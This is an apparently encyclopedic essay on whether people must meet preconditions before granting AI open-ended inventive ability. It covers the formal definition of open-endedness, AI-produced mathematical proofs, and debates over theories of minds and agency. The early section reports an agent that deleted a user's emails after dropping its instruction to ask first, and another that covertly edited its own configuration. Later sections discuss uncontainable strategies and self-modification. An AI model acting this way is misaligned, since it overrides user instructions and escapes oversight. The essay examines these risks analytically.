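# Preconditions for giving AI systems open-ended creative and inventive ability

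## What it means to let an AI invent, and what AI already invents

An AI system has inventive ability when it can produce ideas, designs or proofs that are new and useful to people. Leading AI systems already have this ability in mathematics, software and parts of science, and people disagree about how far developers should extend it. Some writers want to set preconditions, which are things people must know, build or show before they grant an AI system a given power. Proposed preconditions include a theory of minds, an understanding of human cognition, a design without goals, and safeguards that have passed tests. Other writers think such preconditions are unnecessary, harmful or unenforceable.

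The dispute arises because someone who asks an AI for new science does not know beforehand what a correct answer looks like, as they would if they asked a program to sort a list. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the safety of AI that keeps producing novelty, imagine a system that makes a long run of scientific discoveries. Many would be benign, but some might help a person make a dangerous biological agent, and nobody could tell at the start which discoveries would come later. Knowledge that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is called dual-use. Yet an inventor whose output everyone could predict would be of little value. Sheth and colleagues regard open-ended discovery as key to problems that people cannot solve by pursuing a stated objective, and Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*,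 argue that no AI could surpass humans across the board without it.

The question became more pressing in November 2026, when a mathematician and an AI system finished a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many forecasters update their numbers only occasionally, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who infers that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. The strength of that inference depends on how much of AI research has a test as definite as the one for a mathematical proof.

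### Four powers in one word

"Creativity" covers four powers: generating new ideas for a given problem, choosing the problem, acting on the ideas in the world, and changing the system that produces the ideas. A developer can grant one of these while withholding another.

Generating ideas is the most familiar form of AI invention. For example, a mathematician gives the system a conjecture and it returns a proof. The person sets the question and often the test of a good answer, so the system chooses only how to reach an answer.

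A system that chooses its own problems also helps decide what is worth inventing. Limited forms of this exist. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. People built the space of tasks, which allows 25 billion variants, but an automatic procedure picks the next ones based on how much the agent stands to learn from them.

Acting on an idea requires agency, the disposition to choose actions to bring about outcomes in the world. A chemist who receives a proposed molecule can decide not to make it, while a system that controls the laboratory equipment could make it itself. A system with agency can do damage without being inventive. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent, running on the software OpenClaw, that had access to a user's real inbox and an instruction to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the mechanism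 that condenses old context dropped the instruction. The agent continued its task and began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely.

OpenClaw also gives a small example of a system changing itself. According to a report that Sheth and colleagues cite, one agent scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the drift in its behaviour for two weeks. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train AI systems, takes this much further. Its end point is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

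A restriction can target any of these powers. A company could let a model work on proofs without a network connection, which limits only what the model can do with its ideas. The company could also give the model a fixed list of problems, or stop it from editing its own instructions and memory. Or it could block whole fields of inquiry, such as pathogen design, and only this last measure limits the ideas themselves. Someone who says that AI should not be creative may object to just one of the four powers.

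The separation is incomplete. A person who reads a system's idea can act on it, so cutting off the system's tools does little to contain a recipe for a weapon. A system working on an assigned problem also chooses its own intermediate problems, and in a long proof, choosing them may be most of the work.

The powers call for different treatment because verifiers exist for only some of them. A verifier is a procedure that tests a proposed idea, such as a proof checker, a simulation, an experiment or an expert's review. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Where a sound verifier exists, alignment matters less for the correctness of an answer, because a false proof fails the check whatever the system was pursuing. No comparable check exists for the choice of a problem or for an irreversible action, so people must rely on the system's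 aims or on external limits in those cases.

### The definition of open-endedness

Inventing one thing is different from inventing indefinitely. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a definition precise enough that one could in principle prove whether a system keeps inventing. Their definition relies on an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce next.

A system produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An artifact can be any output, such as a proof, a program, a molecule, a hypothesis or a behaviour. An observer keeps a statistical model of the sequence. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly the observer, having seen the artifacts up to time t, predicts the artifact at a later time T, so a higher loss means a bigger surprise. E is the average over the randomness in the system's output.

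The system shows novelty if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning at any time t, every later artifact must eventually be followed by one that this observer finds harder to predict. Surprise need not rise at every step or grow without bound, but it must never reach a maximum.

The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

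This means that an observer who has seen more of the earlier artifacts predicts a later one better. A system is open-ended from that observer's point of view if and only if both conditions hold.

Suppose that a system designs aircraft and an engineer tries to predict the designs. The losses might run as follows.

| The engineer has studied | Loss on design 20 | Loss on design 30 |
|---|---|---|
| the first 10 designs | 1.0 | 1.6 |
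| the first 20 designs | already seen | 1.2 |

The engineer who stopped learning at design 10 predicts design 30 less accurately than design 20 (a loss of 1.6, against 1.0), as novelty requires. Studying ten more designs cuts the loss on design 30 to 1.2, as learnability requires. Both conditions hold for these steps, but the full definition requires them to hold at every step, which no finite table can establish.

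If the designs are replaced with pure noise, and the engineer already knows it is noise, the loss is 2.0 on every item, however many the engineer has seen. Later items are no harder to predict than earlier ones, and further study doesn't improve the predictions, so the sequence is neither novel nor learnable. Hughes and colleagues discuss a slightly different case, in which a television shows static to a viewer who does not yet know what static is like. They count the static as learnable because the viewer's model approaches the true distribution, but they rule it out as open-ended because the novelty ends once the model has settled. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, each switch can surprise the viewer, but the old channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence is novel but not learnable.

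Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a mouse may find new aircraft designs surprising but cannot learn from them, an aerospace engineering student finds them both surprising and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of the field understands them and is not surprised. The judgment also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA keeps surprising a human observer for about a month of training before its novelty levels off, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended. The observer's memory matters too. A person who reads ever harder encyclopedia articles will eventually forget the definition of a derivative, and from then on, having read more articles no longer makes the one on the chain rule easier.

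The definition does not include usefulness. It comes closest in the choice of loss, which lets the observer decide which features of an artifact are worth predicting. But a stream of increasingly subtle chess puzzles could pass both tests without being of much use to anyone.

The definition of open-endedness has no term for harm either, so Sheth and colleagues add one. They write h(A) for the harm that an artifact A would do, and M_t for the observer's state of knowledge at time t. The estimated risk of a future artifact is the expected harm given that knowledge, E[h(A) | M_t], and the artifact counts as acceptably safe if this risk is at or below a threshold ε. They worry that a system could pass at one point and fail later, when an artifact at time t′ falls under the threshold and another at time t* > t′ lies above it. Novelty and learnability alone do not imply that this will happen. A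 system that kept proving stranger theorems, none of which could hurt anyone, would be open-ended without ever exceeding the threshold. The danger comes from the field in which the system works, what people or machines do with its output, and the observer's declining ability to predict future artifacts.

The definition also leaves out intent, and papers that use it differ on whether open-ended systems have fixed objectives. The leading example of an open-ended system in Hughes and colleagues is AlphaGo, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its artifacts are the successive strategies it reached in training. These surprised professional players, who could still improve by studying them, and further training kept producing strategies that beat the improved players. AlphaGo had one fixed objective throughout, to win at Go, so its training was directed search, meaning optimization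 towards a stated objective. Sheth and colleagues, using the same definition, describe open-ended AI as typically lacking any fixed objective, and they derive part of its danger from that lack. The two conditions concern only the sequence of artifacts as the observer sees it, so they do not settle whether an open-ended system has goals or will acquire them.

### What AI had invented by late 2026

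On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, put the number at 372 and called the day one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. An unreleased internal model produced the manuscripts, according to the repository's own description, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in theoretical computer science and neighbouring fields.

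The best known of them is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than one standard method of approximation is NP-hard, or hopelessly slow in the worst case. OpenAI ran its model on the problem, and Lean, a proof assistant, checked each step of the formal proof against a fixed set of logical rules. Human specialists were still working in the area. Three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

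The proof contains a new idea as well as a skilful combination of known tricks. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, told her husband, Aaronson, that it rests on "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She also thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help.

The same October results included a faster way to multiply matrices, the square tables of numbers that much of computing relies on. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n tables. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and later work had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) traces how OpenAI's results reached 9/4 in early October and describes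 a 111-page paper of 24 November whose main theorem states that no method can achieve a lower exponent. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the paper's bound means that any method needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, while the schoolbook method uses a trillion multiplications. The proof is by contradiction. Anyone with a faster method could use it to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network became smaller than a separate theorem allows.

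Human researchers had worked on the problem for more than fifty years before OpenAI's model did. OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean, and outsiders checked the October half by hand. Rafael Pass found an independent constructive proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind. Shpilka (2026) explained it to other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* before the end of the month. The result is valuable because it settles the question, but it will not speed up ordinary software, since it concerns how the number of operations grows for very large matrices.

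The Riemann hypothesis was proved in a different way. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on one line, which would put the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. In this case, then, the person who chose the problem also worked on the solution. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge writes that he set the direction by seeing that two ideas from a much simpler setting might combine and finding the right place in number theory to try them. After that, he says, Anthropic's model Claude "far outpaced" him. An older argument for a related theorem had counted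 how many times a polynomial vanishes at a point, which has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating that count with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and proposed how long the chain should be.

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers written by different programmers in different languages had accepted the proof. But Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a prose version ran past 250,000 pages, that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and that nobody can explain it from end to end.

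There are many other cases besides these famous ones. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a construction that answers a central question in group theory. Some results have no formal proof, and Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error.

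All three famous results are examples of generating ideas. People had already posed the questions, in Riemann's case more than a century and a half earlier, and a proof requires no action in the world beyond running a computer to check it. The amount of human guidance varied widely. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a comparison by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who says that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Invention of this kind therefore no longer requires an expert to guide the model, even if such guidance helped with the hardest problem.

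Mathematics is also an unusually forgiving field in which to let AI invent, because a proof checker can mechanically give a definite verdict on a proof. Testing a new molecule or a hypothesis about disease requires simulations, experiments and expert review, which take longer and can be misleading, and the experiments themselves can be dangerous. AI's record in mathematics is strong evidence that it can have ideas no person had, but much weaker evidence about how people would fare if AI chose the problems or worked in fields where the only way to test an idea is to try it.

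The systems behind these results are more clearly inventive than they are open-ended in the formal sense. The novelty of their work to human observers is hard to doubt, but its learnability is less certain, and a series of proofs from which nobody could learn would not meet the definition, however brilliant. The early evidence is mixed. People understood the matrix multiplication method within weeks, and Alpöge's own timeline for the Riemann proof begins with one of OpenAI's October announcements, so one AI result was contributing to human and machine work on another almost at once. The Riemann proof itself has so far taught its readers little. Sheth and colleagues place most current systems somewhere on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents, which seems the fairest description.

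### The kinds of precondition

AI already invents, so it is too late to set preconditions for invention itself. The open questions are which further powers to grant AI, in which fields, and on what terms. Proposals fall into four groups, depending on whether their supporters first require understanding, a particular design, safeguards, or nothing at all.

The broad demand for understanding is that people should have a theory of minds in general, including artificial ones, before they build machines with unlimited inventive ability. The narrow demand is that they should first understand human cognition, in particular how people come up with new ideas.

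People who trust in how an AI is designed want one that invents without pursuing goals. It would generate ideas freely and leave people to decide whether and how to use them.

Safeguard-based proposals let AI explore within limits that match the stakes, and extend its freedom at each step only if protections have passed tests. Sheth and colleagues broadly take this approach. They want researchers to examine the risks of open-ended AI and develop ways to reduce them before anyone deploys it on a large scale, but they do not ask for a finished theory.

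The remaining position is that there should be no preconditions. Its supporters expect advance restrictions to do more harm than good by blocking discoveries that people need to deal with danger. They would rather correct mistakes as they come to light.

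## The case for a theory of minds before inventive AI

The demand for a broad understanding of minds comes from a worry that what people know about a mind may stop being true as it gains new understanding. They may then be unable to steer it unless they know, in general, what determines a mind's effects on the world. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who publishes as tsvibt, has developed this argument at greater length than anyone else. He spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people, according to the podcast listing *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025).

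*Fundamental question* (tsvibt, 2023) argues that people must answer the question of what determines a mind's effects on the world before they can create minds whose large effects they have specified. A mind here is, roughly, whatever allowed humanity to reshape the Earth, or more of the same. Its effects are the differences between the world with it and the world without it. The essay focuses more on the final direction of these effects than on their size, since a mind may later reverse steps it takes along the way.

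### From new understanding to lost control

People want advanced AI because it could understand things that they don't. In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (tsvibt, 2023), the main statement of the argument, Benson-Tilsen compares this to hiring a plumber. The customer benefits from the plumber's knowledge of pipes without ever learning it. The AI's new understanding is therefore the whole reason to build it, but also the source of the problem.

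Gaining understanding changes a mind. Benson-Tilsen borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. Some changes only add a fact, while others alter how the mind reasons or what it does with its conclusions. A mind that can redesign itself will probably also alter any property it would not choose to keep, and nobody knows which properties a given mind would keep.

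A model of the mind that was accurate before such a change can be wrong after it, even about parts that stayed the same. Code behaves differently when someone rewrites a function it calls, and an agent that adopted a new rule for making decisions could act very differently while keeping the same goal. The plumber's customer knows that the plumber can fix a valve and can't soundproof a room, which is enough for the customer's purposes. But if the plumber keeps learning, he may find new uses for skills the customer never understood, and the customer's idea of what he can do will become outdated.

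People usually cope with changes in one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Benson-Tilsen calls this gemini modeling, because the observer uses a mental twin of the other person's idea. It works only if the ideas around the twin are similar to those around the original. An outsider who hears set theorists discuss "HOD mice" can tell that they are reasoning, but can't check the reasoning or see what follows from it. A mind that went far beyond human knowledge would put everyone in the outsider's position, and each alien idea would make the ideas around it harder to interpret.

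Much of the new structure might not be explicit even to the mind that has it. People walk without knowing how they do it, so an observer can learn only so much by asking. Knowing how a mind came about isn't enough either. Someone who perfectly understood evolution, which produced the brain, would still not know how brains think. A mind may also deal with one subject in several separate places. An observer who has understood two of them may believe there are no others, while an undiscovered third determines what the mind does.

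The last step in the argument goes from understanding to power. To learn a great deal of new knowledge, a mind has to investigate unfamiliar subjects by itself, and Benson-Tilsen suspects that nobody can cleanly separate this independence from agency. A mind free to explore any subject will also find knowledge that helps with almost any goal. He adds that a little strategic thinking could be enough to turn a knowledgeable mind into one that reshapes the world. He hedges much of this with "might" and "maybe", but the danger depends on it, because a mind nobody understood could still be harmless if it did very little. The observed behaviour of AI research systems is better evidence on this step than his reasoning.

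### Why testing cannot replace the theory

Benson-Tilsen accepts that people would need no theory if they could use unlimited trial and error, running a mind, looking at its effects and adjusting it as many times as they liked. But people can't test even a simple program in every case. A list of 20 different items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would take 77 years to test a sorting function on them all. Programmers trust sorting functions because they understand why the functions work. With a mind that can act in the world, some trials could also do irreversible damage.

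He rejects answers that are true but useless. All of a mind's neurons or transistors and everything in its environment determine its effects, but a designer who had the complete list would not know what to adjust. He wants something small enough to handle that determines the direction of the mind's effects whatever else the mind learns, and that the mind would keep when it modified itself. People should also be able to express their wishes through it, which probably excludes neurons and weights. It could be an object, but it might also be a virtue that the mind holds to or a procedure by which it deliberates.

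Designers cannot avoid the question by specifying every detail of the mind, because such a mind would have no creativity and be nearly useless. If they leave it room to create, they again leave open what purpose its creativity will serve. Benson-Tilsen calls a proposal that hides this choice a shell game. He also admits that his question may have no answer, since perhaps no small part of a mind determines its effects.

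### Four types of novelty

How much a new idea disturbs a mind depends on how the idea fits with what the mind already contains. In *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (tsvibt, 2023), Benson-Tilsen distinguishes four types of novelty, which overlap at the edges, and illustrates them by treating a language as if it were a mind.

| Type | How the novelty relates to the existing mind | Example in a language |
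|---|---|---|
| Endosystemic | It fits in beside the existing parts, in the way they already fit together | A new word |
| Diasystemic | It shifts many existing parts at once, in a consistent pattern | A change in the grammar |
| Parasystemic | It forms a tight system of its own, with loose links to the rest | The jargon of a science |
| Ectosystemic | It stays outside, with a narrow link at most | An encounter with a foreign language |

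Diasystemic novelty, which is change throughout a whole system, is the hardest kind for an observer to deal with. Adding one function to a program leaves the rest as readable as before, but rewriting the whole program in a different style makes everyone's notes about it obsolete. Benson-Tilsen thinks that very capable minds may need changes of this kind, and that observers may find them harder to notice than other changes.

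The type also depends on whose mind is in question. A way of thinking that transforms an AI from within can remain ectosystemic for people who receive only its results. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is already close to an example, because nobody can yet explain it in full.

A profound discovery need not transform the mind that makes it. Quantum mechanics is a standard example of a theory that overturns our picture of the world, but Benson-Tilsen suspects that most people who learn it keep it alongside their everyday sense of how objects behave. If he is right, an AI might go a long way in science before its mind changes in the way he fears.

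### The dilemma of value drift or conflict

In 2022 Benson-Tilsen described a dilemma about the goals of an agent that gains a large amount of new understanding. If the agent absorbs the understanding completely, its values shift. If it doesn't, the understanding comes with a second agency that conflicts with the first. In both cases, anyone relying on the agent's original values is worse off.

The claim about shifting values depends on the link between values and concepts. Suppose W is the set of worlds an agent can conceive of, and a function U gives each world w in W a number for how good it is. New understanding can split w into two worlds, w₁ and w₂, that the agent could not previously tell apart. The single number U(w) doesn't determine what U(w₁) and U(w₂) should be. Doctors faced such a choice when ventilators made it possible to keep a heart beating in a patient whose brain had permanently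 stopped working. The aim of keeping patients alive had covered heart and brain together, so someone had to decide which mattered.

So new concepts can force a choice about values, but that choice may not go against the old values, and it may not come up often. An agent that values correct proofs could learn a great deal of mathematics without having to reconsider what a correct proof is. Benson-Tilsen found it unclear whether absorbed understanding has to change an agent's values. He suggested that the agent could avoid such a change by following new understanding only where it describes the consequences in a way that has an unambiguous meaning in the old terms. For example, if an AI recommends a drug based on biology that no doctor understands, and predicts that fewer patients will die, doctors can judge that prediction in terms they already have.

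The escape is weak because a clear description can be incomplete. Around 1930, a chemist could truthfully have described the new refrigerants called CFCs as neither flammable nor poisonous. Everyone knew what those words meant, but the description left out the damage to the ozone layer, which scientists did not connect with CFCs until the 1970s. The doctors would therefore also need assurance that the AI had listed every consequence they would care about, and they could get that only from the biology they don't understand. The rule also blocks any discovery whose benefits people can't yet express.

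The claim about conflict depends on the idea that understanding has no effect until something applies it. A computer can hold a detailed simulation of a coffee cup, but the simulation lacks the abilities that come with a person's idea of a cup, such as picking one up or talking about it. Benson-Tilsen infers that when understanding arrives faster than an agent can absorb it, some other agency must be applying it. The agent then has to take advice it can't fully check, from a source whose aims may differ from its own.

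But different aims need not lead to conflict. The plumber has aims of his own, and his customers mostly end up with working pipes. The agency that applies the new understanding could also belong to the people who use the system. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay on capabilities without desires, points out that agents often take some of their features from one system and some from another. It makes no strong claim that AI built this way would be easy to make or useful. Serious conflict arises only if a second agency has aims incompatible with those of the first and is strong enough to pursue them anyway. Benson-Tilsen guessed that the solution lies in absorbing the understanding. He reasoned that people want to understand more, so human values must somehow be compatible with doing so.

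### What people can know about a mind they cannot follow

An observer can know how a mind's efforts will end without knowing what it will think along the way. Benson-Tilsen grants that an observer can guess that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, will win a game without being able to guess his moves. If an agent wanted only one thing, an observer could tell where its efforts were heading no matter how much it learned. If a program works perfectly and is searching for a unique answer that people can check, they can ignore how it finds that answer.

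The case of the checkable search covers the machine-checked proofs that make up much of what AI has invented so far. A theorem can have many proofs, but a formal proof can do little except prove its theorem. A molecule, by contrast, can pass every test for the property people asked for and also have effects that nobody tested for. Benson-Tilsen borrows the name "X-and-only-X" for this problem. People can check that a result does X, but they want to know that the system optimized it for X alone.

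Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do (*Cognitive uncontainability*, 2015). The usual reason is that the agent is smarter than they are. For example, anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as it did. But a less capable system can also be uncontainable if it searches among options that people find hard to think about.

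How well an AI can be contained depends on the setting. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. Yudkowsky warns that every such game runs on a machine in the real world. If a tic-tac-toe program could use its circuits as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, it would have options that the rules of the game don't suggest.

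Under strong uncontainability, people would not recognize the agent's winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. Human reviewers could be in the same position even if they saw an AI's whole plan. A working air conditioner would soon have persuaded the eleventh-century observer, so the difficulty is greatest when nobody can safely test the idea first.

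### How much understanding MIRI asks for

Nate Soares of MIRI also thinks the missing piece is a set of concepts. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, argues that people plausibly need a lot of serial work, where each stage has to wait for the one before it, to understand how to aim artificial general intelligence (AGI) reliably at a chosen task. AGI is AI that can do most kinds of thinking that people can. In the worst case, he writes, progress might need a new generation of researchers who have grown up with a half-finished version of the theory. Hiring more people would then do little to shorten the wait, whereas many people can observe how current systems behave at the same time.

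MIRI doesn't ask for certainty that an AI is safe. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no, noting that a proof about an AI would be only as good as its assumptions about the physical world. In the "rowhammer" attack, for example, a program rapidly changes the memory cells on either side of a protected cell until the electromagnetic disturbance alters the protected cell too, even though a proof based on the circuit diagram would have ruled this out. The supplement argues for stopping because people are so far from being able to make a friendly superhuman AI that disaster is the expected outcome.

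In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says he doesn't care what method is used as long as it gives a significant chance that anybody survives. He would value a theory of minds as grounds for confidence, but he would accept other grounds if someone found them. Benson-Tilsen, however, treats the understanding itself as necessary for designers.

### Objections

Benson-Tilsen's argument is informal. He acknowledges using words such as "agency" and "values" without a theory behind them, and most of his steps describe what tends to happen. Critics therefore can't look for a faulty line, as they could in the OpenAI manuscript that had a sign error, and he proposes no experiment that would prove him wrong. The title of *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, an essay on his field, reflects this problem. An informal argument can still be right, but uncertainty accumulates along a chain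 of plausible steps. Five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being true, would have only about a 33% chance of all being true. Benson-Tilsen's steps are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but the step from novelty to agency is doubtful enough alone to leave his conclusion open.

His argument applies to "far-ranging" voyages of novelty, but he also gives no threshold for what counts as far-ranging. Claude's chain of theta lifts was a new idea in a field that experts had studied for more than a century. If that was far-ranging, then far-ranging novelty can take a form that a machine can check. Otherwise, he needs a measure that explains why it doesn't count. Part of the difficulty is that his argument concerns novelty inside the mind, while other people mostly see novelty in what the mind produces. For example, a model whose weights stay fixed while it works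 could write a proof that nobody expected and be the same model afterwards.

Benson-Tilsen wants the designer to know that some element of the mind specifies its effects, but he doesn't say how confident the designer must be for the theory to be good enough. If the question has no answer, which he allows is possible, a strict precondition would rule out inventive minds forever, along with any benefits they might bring.

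Some researchers no longer see a reason to wait. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a 2026 news article, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. These are informed opinions, but Transformer maintains that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Even a 5% chance of extinction would justify a large effort to understand AI better, though it is a weaker reason to make all progress wait until that effort succeeds.

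### Later views and the debate about agency

By November 2025, Benson-Tilsen had a more detailed view of values. In *Ah Motiva 2* (tsvibt, 2025), he argues that human values are spread throughout the mind. A friendship, for example, consists partly of habits of attention, such as readily noticing the friend in the street, which can revive a friendship that has faded. It also consists of memories and of skills that require the friend's company. Without all of these, it is hard to see what would remain of the friendship. A designer would therefore not find one small part that holds the values of a humanlike mind, though Benson-Tilsen allows that a more cleanly built mind might be different.

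He also describes a kind of value that could survive as an agent's understanding grows. People who value parliamentary government may have no fixed list of laws in mind, but they want a parliament to decide, even on subjects nobody has thought of yet. If a new technology can shift power away from parliament, and its members can't understand it, they will lose control to whoever can. Benson-Tilsen concludes that such a value is stable only if it can take in new ways of thinking as well as new inventions. This eases the problem of value drift, because an agent could revise its particular aims while keeping its procedure for revising them. His other example of a mind that reinterprets its own aims is a corrigible AI, one disposed to accept correction. It would treat its plans, and even its sense of what counts as a good outcome, as the work of builders who may have made mistakes. He doesn't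 explain how to build an AI with that attitude.

He doesn't expect anyone to finish the theory soon. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (tsvibt, 2025), which draws on about a decade of his work on the problem, says that no one is remotely close to knowing how to find a solution. He thinks stopping research that makes AGI more capable is more important than working on the theory, and that increasing human intelligence is a better investment. He co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to pursue that second aim through human germline engineering. In practice, his precondition means a halt of unknown length, during which more intelligent people might eventually develop the theory.

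Cole Wyeth, who works in the same field, questioned whether researchers lack the basic concepts in *We are confused about agency* (2026). People in the field often use the phrase in his title as a reason to delay AI until certain mathematical research is complete. Wyeth puts the chance that the phrase misdescribes the state of knowledge at about 65%. He argues that statistics, economics and computer science already share powerful concepts for describing agents. He also suggests that agency may resemble biological life, which has some unifying principles and a great variety of mechanisms, in which case there may be no single elegant theory to find.

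Richard Ngo, another researcher, replied that the current theory, which describes agents as maximizing expected utility, has anomalies that are clues to a better theory, much as problems in physics were before Einstein. Wyeth answered that the current theory works well for ideal agents, and that there may never be such a clean theory for agents with limited computing power. He compared AI safety to the Moon landing, which engineers achieved by overcoming particular obstacles. Another participant thought the field had only reached the stage of the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published more than sixty years before the landing.

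Benson-Tilsen, who had by then left alignment research, pointed out in the discussion that a biologist in 1900 had plenty of facts and a theory of evolution but knew nothing about the networks through which genes regulate one another. Wyeth asked why a mind's effects should have a neat explanation when the development of an embryo or an ecosystem has none. Benson-Tilsen replied that a mind, unlike an ecosystem, can aim itself.

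Wyeth's most effective point was that designers might come to understand one carefully built mind without a theory of minds in general, just as programmers can write programs that they are able to verify even though they can't verify every program they are given. Benson-Tilsen conceded that people may not need to understand all minds, or even most of them. But he maintained that they can't design a single one that works without understanding minds somewhat more generally, and admitted that he didn't know how much more. Another participant offered a more definite standard, the clarity of a nuclear engineer who can predict a power plant's energy output and prepare for the ways it might fail.

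Wyeth and Benson-Tilsen disagree less than Wyeth's title suggests. Wyeth accepts that people lack the concepts they need to align AI, but he would look for them in narrower questions, such as what it means for a system to reliably allow correction. Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone can settle those questions separately, because a mind that modifies itself may discard the part they studied. He thinks that only a broader understanding of minds would show which parts will last. For example, he believes he would keep his decision never to torture anyone pointlessly, however much he changed himself. A theory of one design may be enough if designers can build an AI that invents without rewriting itself. But if an AI has to keep changing itself to keep inventing, it is much harder to do without the broader understanding Benson-Tilsen wants.

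## The case for understanding human cognition first

The human mind is the only kind of inventive mind with a long track record, and scientists can study it directly. Some writers therefore want people to understand it before they give AI open-ended inventive ability. This is a smaller demand than a theory of all minds, but it could mean four different things. People might have to explain how they come up with new ideas, explain how human values and social instincts arise, copy a human brain into a computer before building other kinds of advanced AI, or build AI that reasons only in ways people do.

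Copying a brain, explaining kindness, and explaining invention require different knowledge. Engineers might copy a brain without knowing how it thinks, just as a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read. A scientist could also discover where kindness comes from without knowing how people think of theorems.

### Explaining how people have new ideas

The physicist David Deutsch argued in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks* that nobody could program an artificial general intelligence without a new theory of how brains create explanations. He was writing about what programmers could achieve and didn't propose a safety rule. Anyone who wants to turn his claim into a safety rule has to add that understanding the mechanism would let designers predict what it produces, or at least set bounds on it.

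Linguistics suggests how useful an understanding of human cognition would be. Noam Chomsky and his followers distinguish between knowing a language and using it. A grammar is a finite set of rules that generates an unlimited number of sentences. A linguist who knew the whole grammar of English could rule out many strings of words, but could not tell which of the permitted sentences a person would say next. An account of how people generate ideas might similarly show what a machine built the same way could never think of, without helping anyone predict its next idea. Knowing that limit makes people safer only if it excludes the dangerous ideas, and the rules of English grammar don't exclude instructions for making poison.

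Chomsky doubts that science will ever explain how people use language creatively. *Do submarines swim?* (Carchidi, 2022) sets out the reasoning. There is no limit to the number or kinds of sentences a person can produce. What people say is also not tied to any particular stimulus. They can talk about elephants when there are none nearby, and about poetry when there are. Yet what they say is usually appropriate to the situation. Science can explain behaviour by finding its causes, or describe it with probabilities if it is random. Chomsky thinks that speech is neither caused by its circumstances nor random, and calls its creative use a mystery. Carchidi considers an explanation possible in principle but unlikely.

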